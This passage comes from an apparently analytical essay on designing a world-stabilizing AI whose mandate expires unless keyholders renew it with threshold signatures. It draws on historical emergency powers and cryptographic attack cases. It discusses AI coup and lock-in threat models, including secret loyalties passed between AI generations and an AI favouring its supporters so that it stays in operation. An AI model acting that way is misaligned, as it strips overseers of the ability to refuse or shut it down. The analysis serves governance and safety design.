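The evidence on emergencies has the same weakness. Political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney combined country experts' ratings of democracy from the V-Dem project with records of declared emergencies in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They accounted for other factors, such as economic development and inequality, as they explained in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The first edition of their study found that a democracy was 59% more likely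 to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), put the figure at 75% for the same number of countries and the same years, which suggests that the exact figure depends on choices in the analysis.

A 75% increase is also small in absolute terms if the starting risk is low. If 2% of democracies began to erode in an ordinary year (an invented figure), 3.5% would do so in a year with an emergency. Emergencies are common, though, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016 (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021, *Emergencies*).

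Emergencies and democratic decline could be associated for several reasons. An emergency might give a leader the tools to weaken democracy. A leader who already intends to weaken it might declare an emergency as a first step. Or a war or an attempted coup might cause both the emergency and the decline. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. The Israel Democracy Institute described how emergency powers and emergency rhetoric damaged five formerly stable democracies. Because it chose only countries that had declined, its comparison can't show how often emergencies end harmlessly.

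Neither edition of the study isolates the effect of renewal, and Turkey's case shows why that would be hard. After a failed coup in July 2016, the government declared a state of emergency, jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. Parliament extended the emergency seven times, for three months each time, and let it expire in July 2018. A table of emergencies would count this one as temporary, even though voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency in a referendum held under it, and parliament wrote some of its powers into ordinary law after it expired.

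Researchers who study these dangers still favour end dates. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) called fixed time limits best practice and rated 47 countries' Covid-19 measures as unlikely to do lasting harm to democracy. Its leading example of the opposite was Hungary, which had just let its prime minister rule by decree indefinitely. But El Salvador's emergency powers have lasted despite a very strict time limit, so a short term is not enough to make a power temporary.

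### England's Mutiny Acts

In England, renewal did restrain a ruler. Parliament had feared armies for much of the seventeenth century, first the king's and then its own. The Bill of Rights of 1689 therefore made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. That spring some soldiers mutinied, and Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which allowed courts-martial to punish mutiny and desertion, including by death. The act lasted about seven months. Parliament then passed new versions, usually for a year at a time, for almost two centuries.

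The king commanded the army, but his officers could lawfully discipline it in peacetime only while Parliament kept renewing the act. Parliament also approved the money for soldiers' pay. A king who tried to rule without Parliament would soon have been unable to pay his troops or lawfully court-martial deserters.

Parliament did use its power to refuse. After England made peace with France in 1697, the House of Commons insisted on cutting the army to a fraction of its wartime size. William III wanted a larger army and was angry enough to draft a speech of abdication, but he gave way. Parliament also let the Mutiny Act lapse in 1698 and did not pass another until the next war was approaching.

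It is hard to say how much of this the Mutiny Acts achieved on their own, because Parliament's control of money had a similar effect. The Crown could also influence the members of Parliament who renewed its powers by giving them paid offices and pensions. Critics complained that these "placemen" voted as the king's ministers wished. A clause in the Act of Settlement of 1701 would have banned them from the Commons, but Parliament repealed it before it took effect. The Crown could buy some votes this way, but never enough to guarantee Parliament's consent.

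Renewal eventually became routine in England too. Parliament renewed the Mutiny Act far more times than the Salvadoran Assembly has renewed the state of exception, so the number of renewals alone doesn't show that a check has failed.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who used the power | Who could renew it | What a lapse would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling Act | Hitler's government | A Reichstag of Nazi deputies, and finally Hitler | Almost nothing, as no rival institution was left |
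| El Salvador | Bukele's government | An Assembly that backs him by 57 to 3 | Restore three suspended rights |
| US national emergencies | The president | The president | End the powers tied to that emergency |
| Mutiny Acts | The Crown | Parliament | Leave officers unable to court-martial soldiers in peacetime |

Neither the length of the term nor the number of votes required explains the difference. El Salvador's suspension has the shortest term, 30 days, yet it has been renewed without a break. It needs a three-quarters vote and the Enabling Act originally needed two thirds, while the Mutiny Act needed only a simple majority in each house.

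It mattered much more whether those who could refuse renewal depended on the ruler seeking it. Parliament could refuse William and still sit the next year, while a Reichstag deputy who refused Hitler in 1937 would have been in serious danger. The second difference was whether a lapse took away something the ruler needed. William needed disciplined soldiers, but by 1943 Hitler's officials could discuss letting the Enabling Act lapse because they expected nothing to change.

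Four cases can't prove a general rule, especially such well-known ones. Temporary arrangements can also end by being replaced, as the interim arrangement for the satellite organisation Intelsat was. But the comparison does suggest what to examine in the design of an expiring AI. If a hardware limit really stops the AI, a lapse would hurt anyone who relies on it, which would give the nine keyholders the same advantage that Parliament had. They would also begin with some independence, because they do not command the AI, but that independence would be hard to keep.

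### How an AI could strengthen the people who renew it

Keyholders can trade their signatures for concessions, as the EU's governments have shown. Suppose six of the nine jointly agree to sign only if the AI shares its intelligence with their governments first. The AI's operators want the renewal, so they agree. Over the next ten years, the six governments become better informed and more secure than their rivals. By the next renewal, they have more to lose from a lapse, and everyone else has less to threaten them with. They can then ask for more, such as a say in who replaces a retiring keyholder. Each renewal makes refusal at the next one less likely.

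An AI's temporary powers can become permanent without anyone planning it. The AI might favour its supporters because its operators trained it on their approval, or because it aims to stay in operation. Even an AI that treated everyone equally would become harder to switch off as people forgot how to manage without it. Armies would shrink under its protection, and the agencies that used to watch for dangerous AI projects would close.

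The chance of refusal may also fall for a good reason: keyholders who have watched an AI behave well for thirty years have better grounds to renew it than they had at the start. From outside, a board that has learned to trust a safe AI looks much like one that the AI has enriched, since both renew every time. It would help to know whether a keyholder could still refuse without losing their position, money or safety.

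Human rulers go through a similar process, but their dependence on other people limits it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may stop cooperating. AI that could do all these jobs would remove that dependence, so a ruler could withstand strikes and would not need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. After a coup, the new ruler could even replace the people who helped carry it out.

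Replacing soldiers with robots would take away what made the Mutiny Acts effective. William's soldiers expected pay and might have deserted without it, but robots don't need pay and could keep operating after their legal authority ran out. The only equivalent of desertion would be hardware that stops working on the end date, and people in control of a very capable AI would have years to have it design replacements.

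Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. Leaders could openly install AI systems that obey only them. They could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which might pass from one generation to the next if each helps design its successor. Or they could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and arm a takeover. A secret loyalty would be especially damaging to an expiring mandate. If a world-stabilizing AI secretly obeyed one keyholder, the votes of the other eight would have no effect.

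Their argument is about what AI could make possible, and no coup of this kind has happened. They also believe countermeasures could make the risk very low. They recommend that AI systems follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise, that independent teams check these systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers so that no one person can command enough of it to seize power. They advise against putting AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

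A world-stabilizing AI fits badly with this advice, although its supporters would call it an exception because it exists to reduce other risks. An AI built to prevent rival projects may leave no independent supplier to check it against, and nobody with comparable systems to resist keyholders who misuse it.

Keyholders have reason to be careful because a ruler could discard former supporters. A coalition's sixth signer has to consider whether the other five will still need a sixth at the next renewal. Keyholders have the most leverage early on, while the AI still depends on their signatures. A keyholder who has doubts but waits another term may find that refusing no longer has any effect.

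### How quickly the chance of refusal can disappear

If the board refuses the first renewal with probability q₁, the second with probability q₂, and so on, then the mandate survives n renewals with probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

If the board has a 20% chance of refusing each renewal, a mandate's chance of surviving ten renewals is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Every mandate eventually ends, after an average of four renewals. If instead each renewal strengthens the keyholders enough to halve the chance of refusal next time, from 20% to 10%, then 5%, and so on, about 65% of mandates survive ten renewals, and almost all of those are never refused. The table adds a milder case, in which the chance of refusal falls by a tenth each time.

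| Renewals survived | Always 20% | Falls by a tenth each time | Halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 55% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% | 65% |
| 20 | 1% | 15% | 65% |
| Never refused | 0% | 12% | 65% |

If the chance of refusal stays the same at every renewal, the board will almost certainly refuse eventually, but if the chance keeps falling, the board may never refuse. Provided no single refusal is certain, a mandate has some chance of lasting forever if and only if its chances of refusal across all renewals have a finite sum. If the chance halves at each renewal, the sum is 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 percentage points. In the milder case the sum is 200 points, and about one mandate in eight is never refused.

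The chance that a mandate ends at each renewal could also fall slowly enough that the chances add up to infinity. If the chance were 20% divided by the number of the renewal (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on), every mandate would eventually end. But it would take more than 30,000 renewals, or over 300,000 years with ten-year terms, for the share of surviving mandates to fall to the 11% that a constant 20% chance produces after ten renewals.

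If the odds of refusal halve at each renewal, about nine in ten of all refusals come in the first three renewals. A mandate that survives those three has only about a 5% chance of ever being refused. A safeguard that takes effect at the fifth renewal would therefore come after nearly all the real decisions had been made, and rules that make each further renewal harder to obtain would have to take effect early.

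The 20% and the rates of decline are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate them for an AI. El Salvador's renewals offer a rough comparison. If the Assembly had had a constant, independent 20% chance of refusing each month, the odds of 57 extensions in a row would have been about three in a million. The true chance of refusal must have been far lower, probably under 5% a month.

We can't tell from the 57 votes whether that chance fell over time or was close to zero from the beginning, since Bukele's party already dominated the Assembly in 2022. The February 2024 election, held under the state of exception, shows some sign of the loop. His party won 54 of the 60 seats, helped by his popularity as the president who had defeated the gangs and by a reform that had cut the Assembly from 84 seats. But democracy is also supposed to let voters re-elect the people behind a policy they approve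 of.

The odds of refusal can also rise. Keyholders outside the ruling coalition might become alarmed as the coalition grows stronger, and refuse renewal while they still can. The danger that justified the AI might pass, or its operators might make a mistake that frightens everyone. A board whose members change often and owe nothing to the AI could keep the odds of refusal fairly steady.

### How long it could last

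Even rulers who escape every other limit on their power eventually die. Hitler was thinking about this when he turned down the 1937 draft. Morsey quotes a participant who recalled Hitler telling the cabinet that he could govern without real opposition because he had won the people's trust, but that no successor could do the same, and any successor would have to answer to the Reichstag. Whatever he really intended, he assumed that an arrangement built around one man would have to change when that man was gone.

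AI could remove this limit too. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Institutions have always drifted from their aims because they had to pass them on to new people, who misunderstood them or wanted something else. A digital mind can be copied exactly, and error correction can keep the copies identical for as long as anyone maintains the machines.

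The goals of a working AI might still shift as it learns. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a difficult question arose and ask for its judgement. It could also put the question to many slightly different copies and follow the majority. Backups in many places would protect it from accidents. If it began with military and economic dominance, it could watch every potential rival closely enough to stop any from growing. That would leave few threats apart from alien civilizations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

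Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explicitly claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Their claim assumes that somebody solves alignment, and for the longest time spans it also assumes that most of the world's major powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They think that perhaps almost nobody would want to create something they could not later change. However, a world-stabilizing AI would come close to meeting the condition about major powers from the start, because its mandate gives it the dominance they have to assume.

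The same report also mentions that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. An expiring AI whose board of keyholders always renewed it would be one such institution. Nothing outside the board could change it, and it would end only if the board's members, or the successors they chose, were still willing to refuse renewal. If AI also let people live indefinitely, a possibility the report considers, the board might never need successors.

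The same techniques could preserve a good arrangement. The report gives democratic control of all future decisions as one example of a goal that AGI could maintain, and an AI could in principle follow just as reliably a rule that its own mandate must end. But somebody would have to choose that rule before the first term began, while people without keys could still insist on it.

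## What do threshold signatures guarantee about a renewal?

A threshold signature scheme enforces the k-of-n rule mathematically by making it practically impossible for fewer than k keyholders to produce a valid renewal. It guarantees only that at least k keyholders took part and does not establish why they signed.

### Splitting a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. It splits a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it. The method relies on the number of points needed to determine a curve: two for a straight line, three for a parabola of the form a + bx + cx², and, in general, k for a curve with k coefficients. Shamir hid the secret where the curve crosses the vertical axis and gave each person a different point on the curve.

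Suppose five people want to share the secret number 5 so that any three of them can recover it. The arithmetic wraps around at 17, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 18 becomes 1 and 27 becomes 10. A dealer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 4, and uses the curve

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 4x².

Person 1 gets f(1) = 12. Person 2 gets f(2) = 27, which wraps around to 10. The other three get 16, 13 and 1. The secret is f(0) = 5, which the dealer gives to nobody.

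People 1, 2 and 3 can recover it by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 10 + 1 × 16 = 22, which wraps around to 5 when they subtract 17. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 come from the formula for fitting a parabola through three points, and they depend only on which people take part. People 3, 4 and 5 use 10, −15 and 6, and get 10 × 16 − 15 × 13 + 6 × 1 = −29. Adding 17 twice gives 5 again.

Two people who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret. People 1 and 2, for example, can work out only that the secret is 6 plus person 3's share. That share is equally likely to be any of 17 numbers, so the secret is too, and more computing power can't narrow it down. Real schemes use numbers of around 76 digits, so guessing is hopeless.

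### Signing without assembling the key

If keyholders rebuilt the secret key for each renewal, the computer that did it could keep a copy and sign every later renewal alone. A threshold signature scheme avoids this by having each holder do part of the signing calculation. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such scheme in enough detail for programmers to implement.

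FROST splits up an ordinary kind of signature called a Schnorr signature. A lone signer with secret key s starts by choosing a one-time random number r and publishing a disguised version of it, the commitment. The signer then feeds the commitment, the public key and the message into a hash function, which turns any data into an unpredictable-looking number. Call that number c. The signature consists of the commitment and

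z = r + c × s.

Anyone can check z against the commitment and the public key without learning s.

FROST does this in two rounds. In the first, each participating holder publishes a commitment. In the second, a coordinator sends everyone the message and the list of commitments, and each holder returns

zᵢ = rᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ,

where rᵢ is the holder's one-time number, sᵢ is the holder's share of the key and λᵢ is the multiplier from Shamir's method. The coordinator adds up the contributions. Because the products λᵢ × sᵢ add up to s, the total is a normal signature under a key that nobody has calculated.

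With the shares from the example, a value of 2 for c, and one-time numbers of 4, 6 and 1, the first three people would calculate:

- Person 1: 4 + 2 × 3 × 12 = 76, which wraps around to 8
- Person 2: 6 − 2 × 3 × 10 = −54, which wraps around to 14
- Person 3: 1 + 2 × 1 × 16 = 33, which wraps around to 16

The contributions add up to 38, which wraps to 4. Someone who knew the key and used 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 as the one-time number would get 11 + 2 × 5 = 21, which also wraps to 4. The one-time numbers conceal the shares, so a holder must never reuse one. In the real protocol, each holder uses two one-time numbers and ties one to the message and the list of participants, which prevents a forgery that worked against earlier schemes.

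The AI's hardware would need to store only one public key and check one signature, however many people had signed. A dealer could generate the matching private key, give each keyholder a share and delete the original. But a dealer who secretly kept the original could renew the mandate forever without asking any keyholder.

The holders can instead generate the key together. Each picks a secret number, splits it among the others by Shamir's method, and adds up the shares they receive. That total is their share of a key equal to the sum of all the secret numbers, which nobody has computed. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the trustees who hold decryption keys in online elections, shows that this can fail too. One published version of joint key generation lets a dishonest majority choose the final key and know all of it, while still passing every check the honest trustees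 make. Requiring each trustee to prove that they know their own secret number prevents this.

### What the guarantee covers

A keyholder is captured if an attacker can use their share, whether through theft, bribery or threats. If the scheme is secure, an attacker who controls the coordinator and has captured k − 1 keyholders can't produce a valid signature on a renewal unless an honest keyholder helps to sign it. This holds even if the attacker can get the honest keyholders to sign other documents. On the six-of-nine board, five captured keyholders therefore can't renew the AI's mandate by themselves.

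In some schemes the attacker needs fewer than k holders. *LaTSEC* (2026), which describes a new threshold scheme, uses separate numbers for how many holders must sign and how many corrupted holders the scheme can withstand. The second number must be smaller than the first, but the gap can be more than one. A board might therefore need six signatures for a renewal yet be safe against only three captured members, so anyone judging a design should ask for both numbers.

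The guarantee also assumes that computing FROST's secret key from its public key will stay too hard for anyone to do. Connolly and colleagues state that FROST isn't meant to withstand quantum computers. Anyone who could compute the secret key could renew the mandate without holding any shares. This is a bigger worry for a world-stabilizing AI than for a bank, because the same public key might have to last for many decades, and the AI might be better at mathematics than the people who chose the scheme.

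Cryptographers have newer signatures that should resist quantum computers, but splitting the signing among several parties is difficult. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, notes that the standards for two of the main ones, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, cover signing by one party, not by a threshold group. *LaTSEC* uses the same broad family of mathematics as ML-DSA but relies on a trusted dealer. A board that didn't want to wait for threshold versions could have each member sign separately with a standard signature and have the AI's hardware count six signatures. It could also put the whole key in a secure device that signs after counting six approvals, but then anyone who broke into that device could renew the mandate alone.

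Finally, the guarantee doesn't ensure that six willing keyholders will succeed in signing a renewal. In FROST, any of the six chosen to sign can spoil the signature by sending a faulty contribution or none. The coordinator can identify whoever sent a faulty one, replace them and start again. If three of the nine keyholders were saboteurs who revealed themselves one at a time, the board would need four attempts, and the delay could matter on the last day of a mandate. An add-on protocol called ROAST lets six willing keyholders produce a signature despite the saboteurs.

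### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold makes capture harder but accidental lapses more likely. The table shows this trade-off for a board of seven. At each renewal, each keyholder has a 10% chance of being captured and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable, perhaps because of illness or a lost share. These percentages are invented, and each keyholder's outcomes are independent of the others'.

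| Signatures needed | Captured renewal | Unwanted lapse | At least one unwanted lapse in 20 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 5% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 41% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% | 96% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% | Almost 100% |

Suppose each of seven holders independently has a 10% chance of being captured and the same chance of being unavailable. With a five-of-seven threshold, an attacker must capture at least five holders, and the probability of that is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷, or about 0.018%. An unwanted lapse takes only three unavailable holders and is about 146 times as likely.

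The best number of signatures to require depends on how much worse a captured renewal would be than an unwanted lapse. Moving from four signatures to five makes sense only if a captured renewal would be at least nine times as bad, and moving from five to six only if it would be more than 700 times as bad. If a lapse would leave the world with no protection against catastrophe, it's hard to see how a captured renewal could be that much worse, unless it led to permanent control.

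A high threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to capture enough holders to block a renewal. In this example, each holder is as likely to be captured as to be unavailable, so the lapse column also gives the chance of such a capture. Under the five-of-seven rule, the attacker could demand concessions in 2.6% of renewals but could force a renewal through in only 0.018%.

Adding keyholders can reduce both the risk of a captured renewal and the risk of an unwanted lapse. Under the same assumptions, the six-of-nine board has a 0.006% chance of the first and a 0.8% chance of the second, both lower than for five of seven. This works only if the two new holders are as reliable as the first seven and don't fail together with them, as they might if they all used the same faulty software.

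The table also assumes that no shares are already lost or stolen when each term begins, but losses and thefts carry over from one term to the next. If each holder had a 10% chance of losing their share in each term and nobody replaced lost shares, a five-of-seven board would have only about a 40% chance of still having enough shares for its fifth renewal. If thefts built up in the same way, a thief would have about an 11% chance of holding at least five shares by then, compared with 0.018% at the first renewal.

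The holders can keep stolen shares from accumulating by refreshing all the shares. They jointly create a random curve that passes through zero at x = 0, and each adds the curve's value at their own x to their existing share. Every share changes, but the private and public keys stay the same. A thief who stole two shares before the refresh and three after it can't combine them, provided the honest holders have deleted their old ones. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) explains that separate signing keys have no equivalent. A stolen key stays dangerous until the hardware accepts a new public key in place of the old one.

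### Pre-signing

A signature doesn't prove when it was made. If a coalition controlled six keyholders for one afternoon, it could have them sign the current extension and the next nine as well. With ten-year terms, those extensions would cover a century. Even if a later board voted unanimously to end the mandate, the AI's operators could use the next pre-signed approval.

In the seven-member example, capturing a meeting gives the captor one term, or every remaining term if members can pre-sign later renewals. Over twenty renewals, pre-signing multiplies the expected number of captured terms by about ten.

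An honest board might also be tempted to pre-sign some renewals and keep them in a safe for emergencies, given the 41% chance of an accidental lapse. The EU governments that extended their sanctions listings for 36 months similarly wanted to avoid repeated deadlines. But whoever could open the safe would then have renewal authority, and could use it without anyone reviewing the AI's conduct.

Thieves used stored approvals in April 2026 to take about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain. They needed approvals from only two of the five members of Drift's Security Council. BlockEden.xyz (2026) explains that an approval on Solana normally expires after about 60 to 90 seconds, because it must contain an identifier from a recent batch of transactions. An optional feature removes this limit for people who need to sign offline or collect several approvals.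 The thieves got two council members to sign what looked like routine administrative transactions, and kept the approvals for later. BlockSec (2026) concluded that the feature had bypassed the protection of a short expiry.

Drift happened to change its group of keyholders on 27 March, five days before the theft. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the attackers then had to compromise the new group's signers. Replacing the keys had invalidated the old approvals, but this didn't help for long because the new signers could be deceived in the same way. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributed the theft to North Korean actors who exploited human trust.

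A renewal board could protect itself with a version of Solana's normal rule. Near the renewal date, a public source would publish a random number that nobody could have predicted. The keyholders would sign a message containing that number, the new end date and the scope of the mandate. The hardware would reject any renewal without the right number, including an approval signed ten years earlier.

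This works only if the hardware receives the genuine number and nobody knew it early. Some public randomness services divide the work among several operators, and enough of them acting together could calculate numbers in advance. The hardware could generate its own number instead, but the keyholders would have to trust that the AI hadn't tampered with it.

Fresh randomness stops people from storing signatures, but a captured board could hand over its shares instead. Anyone with six of the nine shares can calculate the key and sign any future number. Refreshing the shares wouldn't help then, because it leaves the key unchanged. The hardware would need a new public key, and whoever had the authority to install one could also choose who holds the new shares. That authority would be as valuable as the power to renew and would need at least as much protection.

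### Lost shares

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, voided an election because one key was lost. The election was for three director and four officer posts and used an online voting system named Helios (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held a key, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could secretly read people's votes. After voting closed, one trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, turned out to have irretrievably lost his key.

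The IACR decided to rerun the election with a two-of-three rule, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). Yung resigned as a trustee, and Turner reported on the technology news site DIGIT that the association would also give trustees clearer written procedures.

The new rule makes it easier for an attacker to read the votes. If each trustee had a 10% chance of losing their key and a 10% chance of being captured, the rule would cut the chance of losing the result from 27% to 2.8%, but raise the chance that an attacker could read the votes from 0.1% to 2.8%. The IACR evidently preferred that risk to another void election.

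Keeping backups is another solution, and Benaloh and colleagues describe several ways to do it. Three trustees sitting around a table can each give a copy of their key to the person on their left, so that any two of them hold all three keys. But each copy can also be stolen, so a board that protected its shares against loss by leaving copies with assistants and in bank vaults might have a lower effective threshold than its rules required.

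The IACR's members could vote again, but if too many of an AI's keyholders lost their shares, its mandate would lapse even if all nine wanted to renew it. They couldn't revive it with another vote unless the designers had prepared for this.

### Deceived signers

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit using a transaction with valid signatures from three of its six signers. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) explains that the signers saw one transaction in their wallet software, but the hackers had them sign another that gave the hackers complete control of the wallet. The hackers emptied it in less than three minutes.

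The hackers had altered the web page the signers used to approve transactions, without stealing the signers' keys or bribing anyone. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes a page that appeared to show a routine transfer to the intended destination. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers had seen the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. The cryptography worked correctly, and requiring a fourth signature might not have stopped the theft, because the fourth signer would probably have looked at the same page.

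A keyholder of a world-stabilizing AI could believe they were signing a ten-year extension when the message actually extended the mandate by fifty years. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check every message before signing, so that they don't approve whatever anyone sends them. This is hard in practice. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees rarely have the expertise or equipment for independent checks. They usually run software someone else gave them and press the buttons they are told to press.

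A renewal board has some advantages over Bybit's staff. It would sign one important document every ten years, so each member could spend days checking it on separate devices with software from different suppliers. The document could also contain only the mandate's name, the new end date and a random number, so a keyholder could read all of it and compare it with a printed copy.

Designers could also limit how much a deceived signer can give away. Bybit's signers lost the whole wallet because their signatures could change who controlled it. If a renewal signature could only add one fixed term to the existing mandate, a deceiver could gain at most one unwanted term from it. Changing the mandate's scope or the list of keyholders would need a separate procedure, preferably with a different key.

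### Sold and rented shares

A keyholder could also sell their share, but they might keep a copy and use it against the buyer's wishes. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes a wallet that removes this risk by keeping the key inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The key's owner never sees the key and can use it only in the ways that the enclave's program allows. Two people can therefore agree to share, rent or sell the use of a key, and the program will enforce their agreement without leaving any public trace. Cryptographers call a key under such restrictions "encumbered".

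*DAO Decentralization* (2023) applied the idea to online organisations whose members vote with cryptographic keys. The researchers published working code for a "Dark DAO", a group that secretly buys votes through encumbered keys. They considered the immediate danger small because few of these organisations were decentralized enough for the scheme to work.

Encumbrance would make hold-up easier on a renewal board by keeping a blocking group together. If four members of the six-of-nine board had placed their shares in enclaves that would not sign until the group got what it wanted, none of them could defect. An outsider who wanted the mandate to lapse could also pay four keyholders not to sign and be sure they would keep their word.

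*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) proposed and prototyped a countermeasure in which an organisation accepts a key only with cryptographic proof that the holder has seen the whole key or could have. An encumbered key can't pass this test, because a holder who had seen the key could copy it and ignore the enclave's restrictions. A renewal board could in principle require this proof for every share, and again after each refresh.

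The proof wouldn't prevent ordinary bribery, since a keyholder who knows their share can still sign for money or give somebody a copy. It would be more useful against bribes not to sign, because a keyholder who took one could still sign, so a buyer would have less reason to pay. But a careful keyholder might want to protect their share from theft by keeping it in a device that never reveals it to anyone, including them, and then they couldn't give the proof.

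### Should anyone know who signed?

Threshold signatures differ in whether they reveal who signed. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) gives the standard definitions, under which an accountable signature identifies every signer and a private one reveals neither the signers nor how many the rules required. Six separate signatures are accountable, because each matches a different person's public key. A FROST signature looks like one made by a single signer, so the public can't tell which six of the nine keyholders approved a renewal. The coordinator can tell, and anyone who watched the messages exchanged during signing might be able to as well.

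Accountable signatures would let people demand an explanation from whoever had renewed the AI's mandate, and would help investigators who suspected that someone had bought the votes. But they would also let the buyer confirm that the bribed keyholders had done what they promised. The AI's operators could see which three keyholders hadn't signed, and might try to have them replaced before the next renewal. This is a serious drawback, because the renewal requirement restrains nobody if keyholders can't safely refuse.

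Accountability also applies only to a renewal that succeeds. If only five keyholders sign, there is no valid renewal to examine. The five could prove that they had signed, which would identify the four who hadn't, but not explain why. One might have lost a share, another might believe that the AI had become dangerous, and the other two might be waiting for a better offer.

Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* describes a compromise in which the public can't tell who signed, but anyone with a secret tracing key can. A board could give the key to a court, which would use it only to investigate bribery or coercion. The court couldn't use the key to renew the mandate. If the key leaked, though, the AI's operators could identify the signers of every past renewal it covered.

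Porechna's *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* describes another way to combine accountability with secret sharing. Each member adds an ordinary signature, which shows who approved, and contributes a share of a one-time secret "seal", which shows that enough members approved. A thief with six signing keys but no seal shares couldn't renew the mandate. Because the signatures and the seal are separate, a board could change to quantum-resistant signatures without redesigning how it divides its authority. But the hardware would have to check both the signatures and the seal, and the signatures would reveal every signer's name to it.

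In most democracies, citizens vote in secret so that nobody can punish them or pay them for their votes, while their representatives vote in public so that citizens can hold them responsible. Keyholders deciding for billions of people are more like representatives, which is a reason to publish their names. But if the AI's operators could punish keyholders for refusing to renew it, they would need the same secrecy as citizens. A board might therefore keep the names secret during each keyholder's term and publish them afterwards, when the keyholder could no longer be removed.

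## Who could hold the keys, and does dividing them among countries help?

The six-of-nine rule works the same way whether the nine keyholders are rival governments or employees of one company. How well it protects everyone else depends on what the keyholders would gain if the AI ran forever and whether anybody could replace them.

### Who decides today

Today's most capable AI systems need no renewal and run until someone stops them, usually the company that built them. OpenAI monitors its models during training and testing, and expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning was a false alarm.

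The US government can also step in, though it has no public procedure for this. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationalities that fast, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific statute limits such orders and that officials needn't publish their reasons.

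A US bill introduced in July 2026 would give the secretary of homeland security a dedicated power to order an AI shutdown in an emergency, but the company would still carry it out, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three such proposals, none of them yet law. If a company refused, officials could not quickly and lawfully cut off its electricity, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

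These are all powers to revoke. A mandate that expired by default would need someone with the power to extend it.

### Six possible holders

| Holder | What endless renewal would bring | Who could remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's leaders | Income and influence from a system they built | The company's board and owners, or its home government |
| One government | Power over every rival | Its own voters and courts |
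| A coalition of governments | A share of that power, and protection from one another | Voters in each country, one government at a time |
| The United Nations | A permanent role for its officials and strongest members | Nobody, in the case of a permanent Security Council member that objects |
| Randomly chosen citizens | Very little, if they serve only once | Their service ends by itself, but the organisers stay |
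| The AI | Its own continued operation | Nobody, once it could renew itself |

Of these, a developer's leaders might be the easiest to overrule, at least at first. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider a company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because its home government has far more force and can take it over. The Fable 5 order was a small example of that power. But if the government did nothing, a company's AI would by default answer to the chief executive or the company's governing bodies, and a chief executive with such an AI could outwit or ignore the board. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government would take the company over, probably in haste and without inviting other countries to take part.

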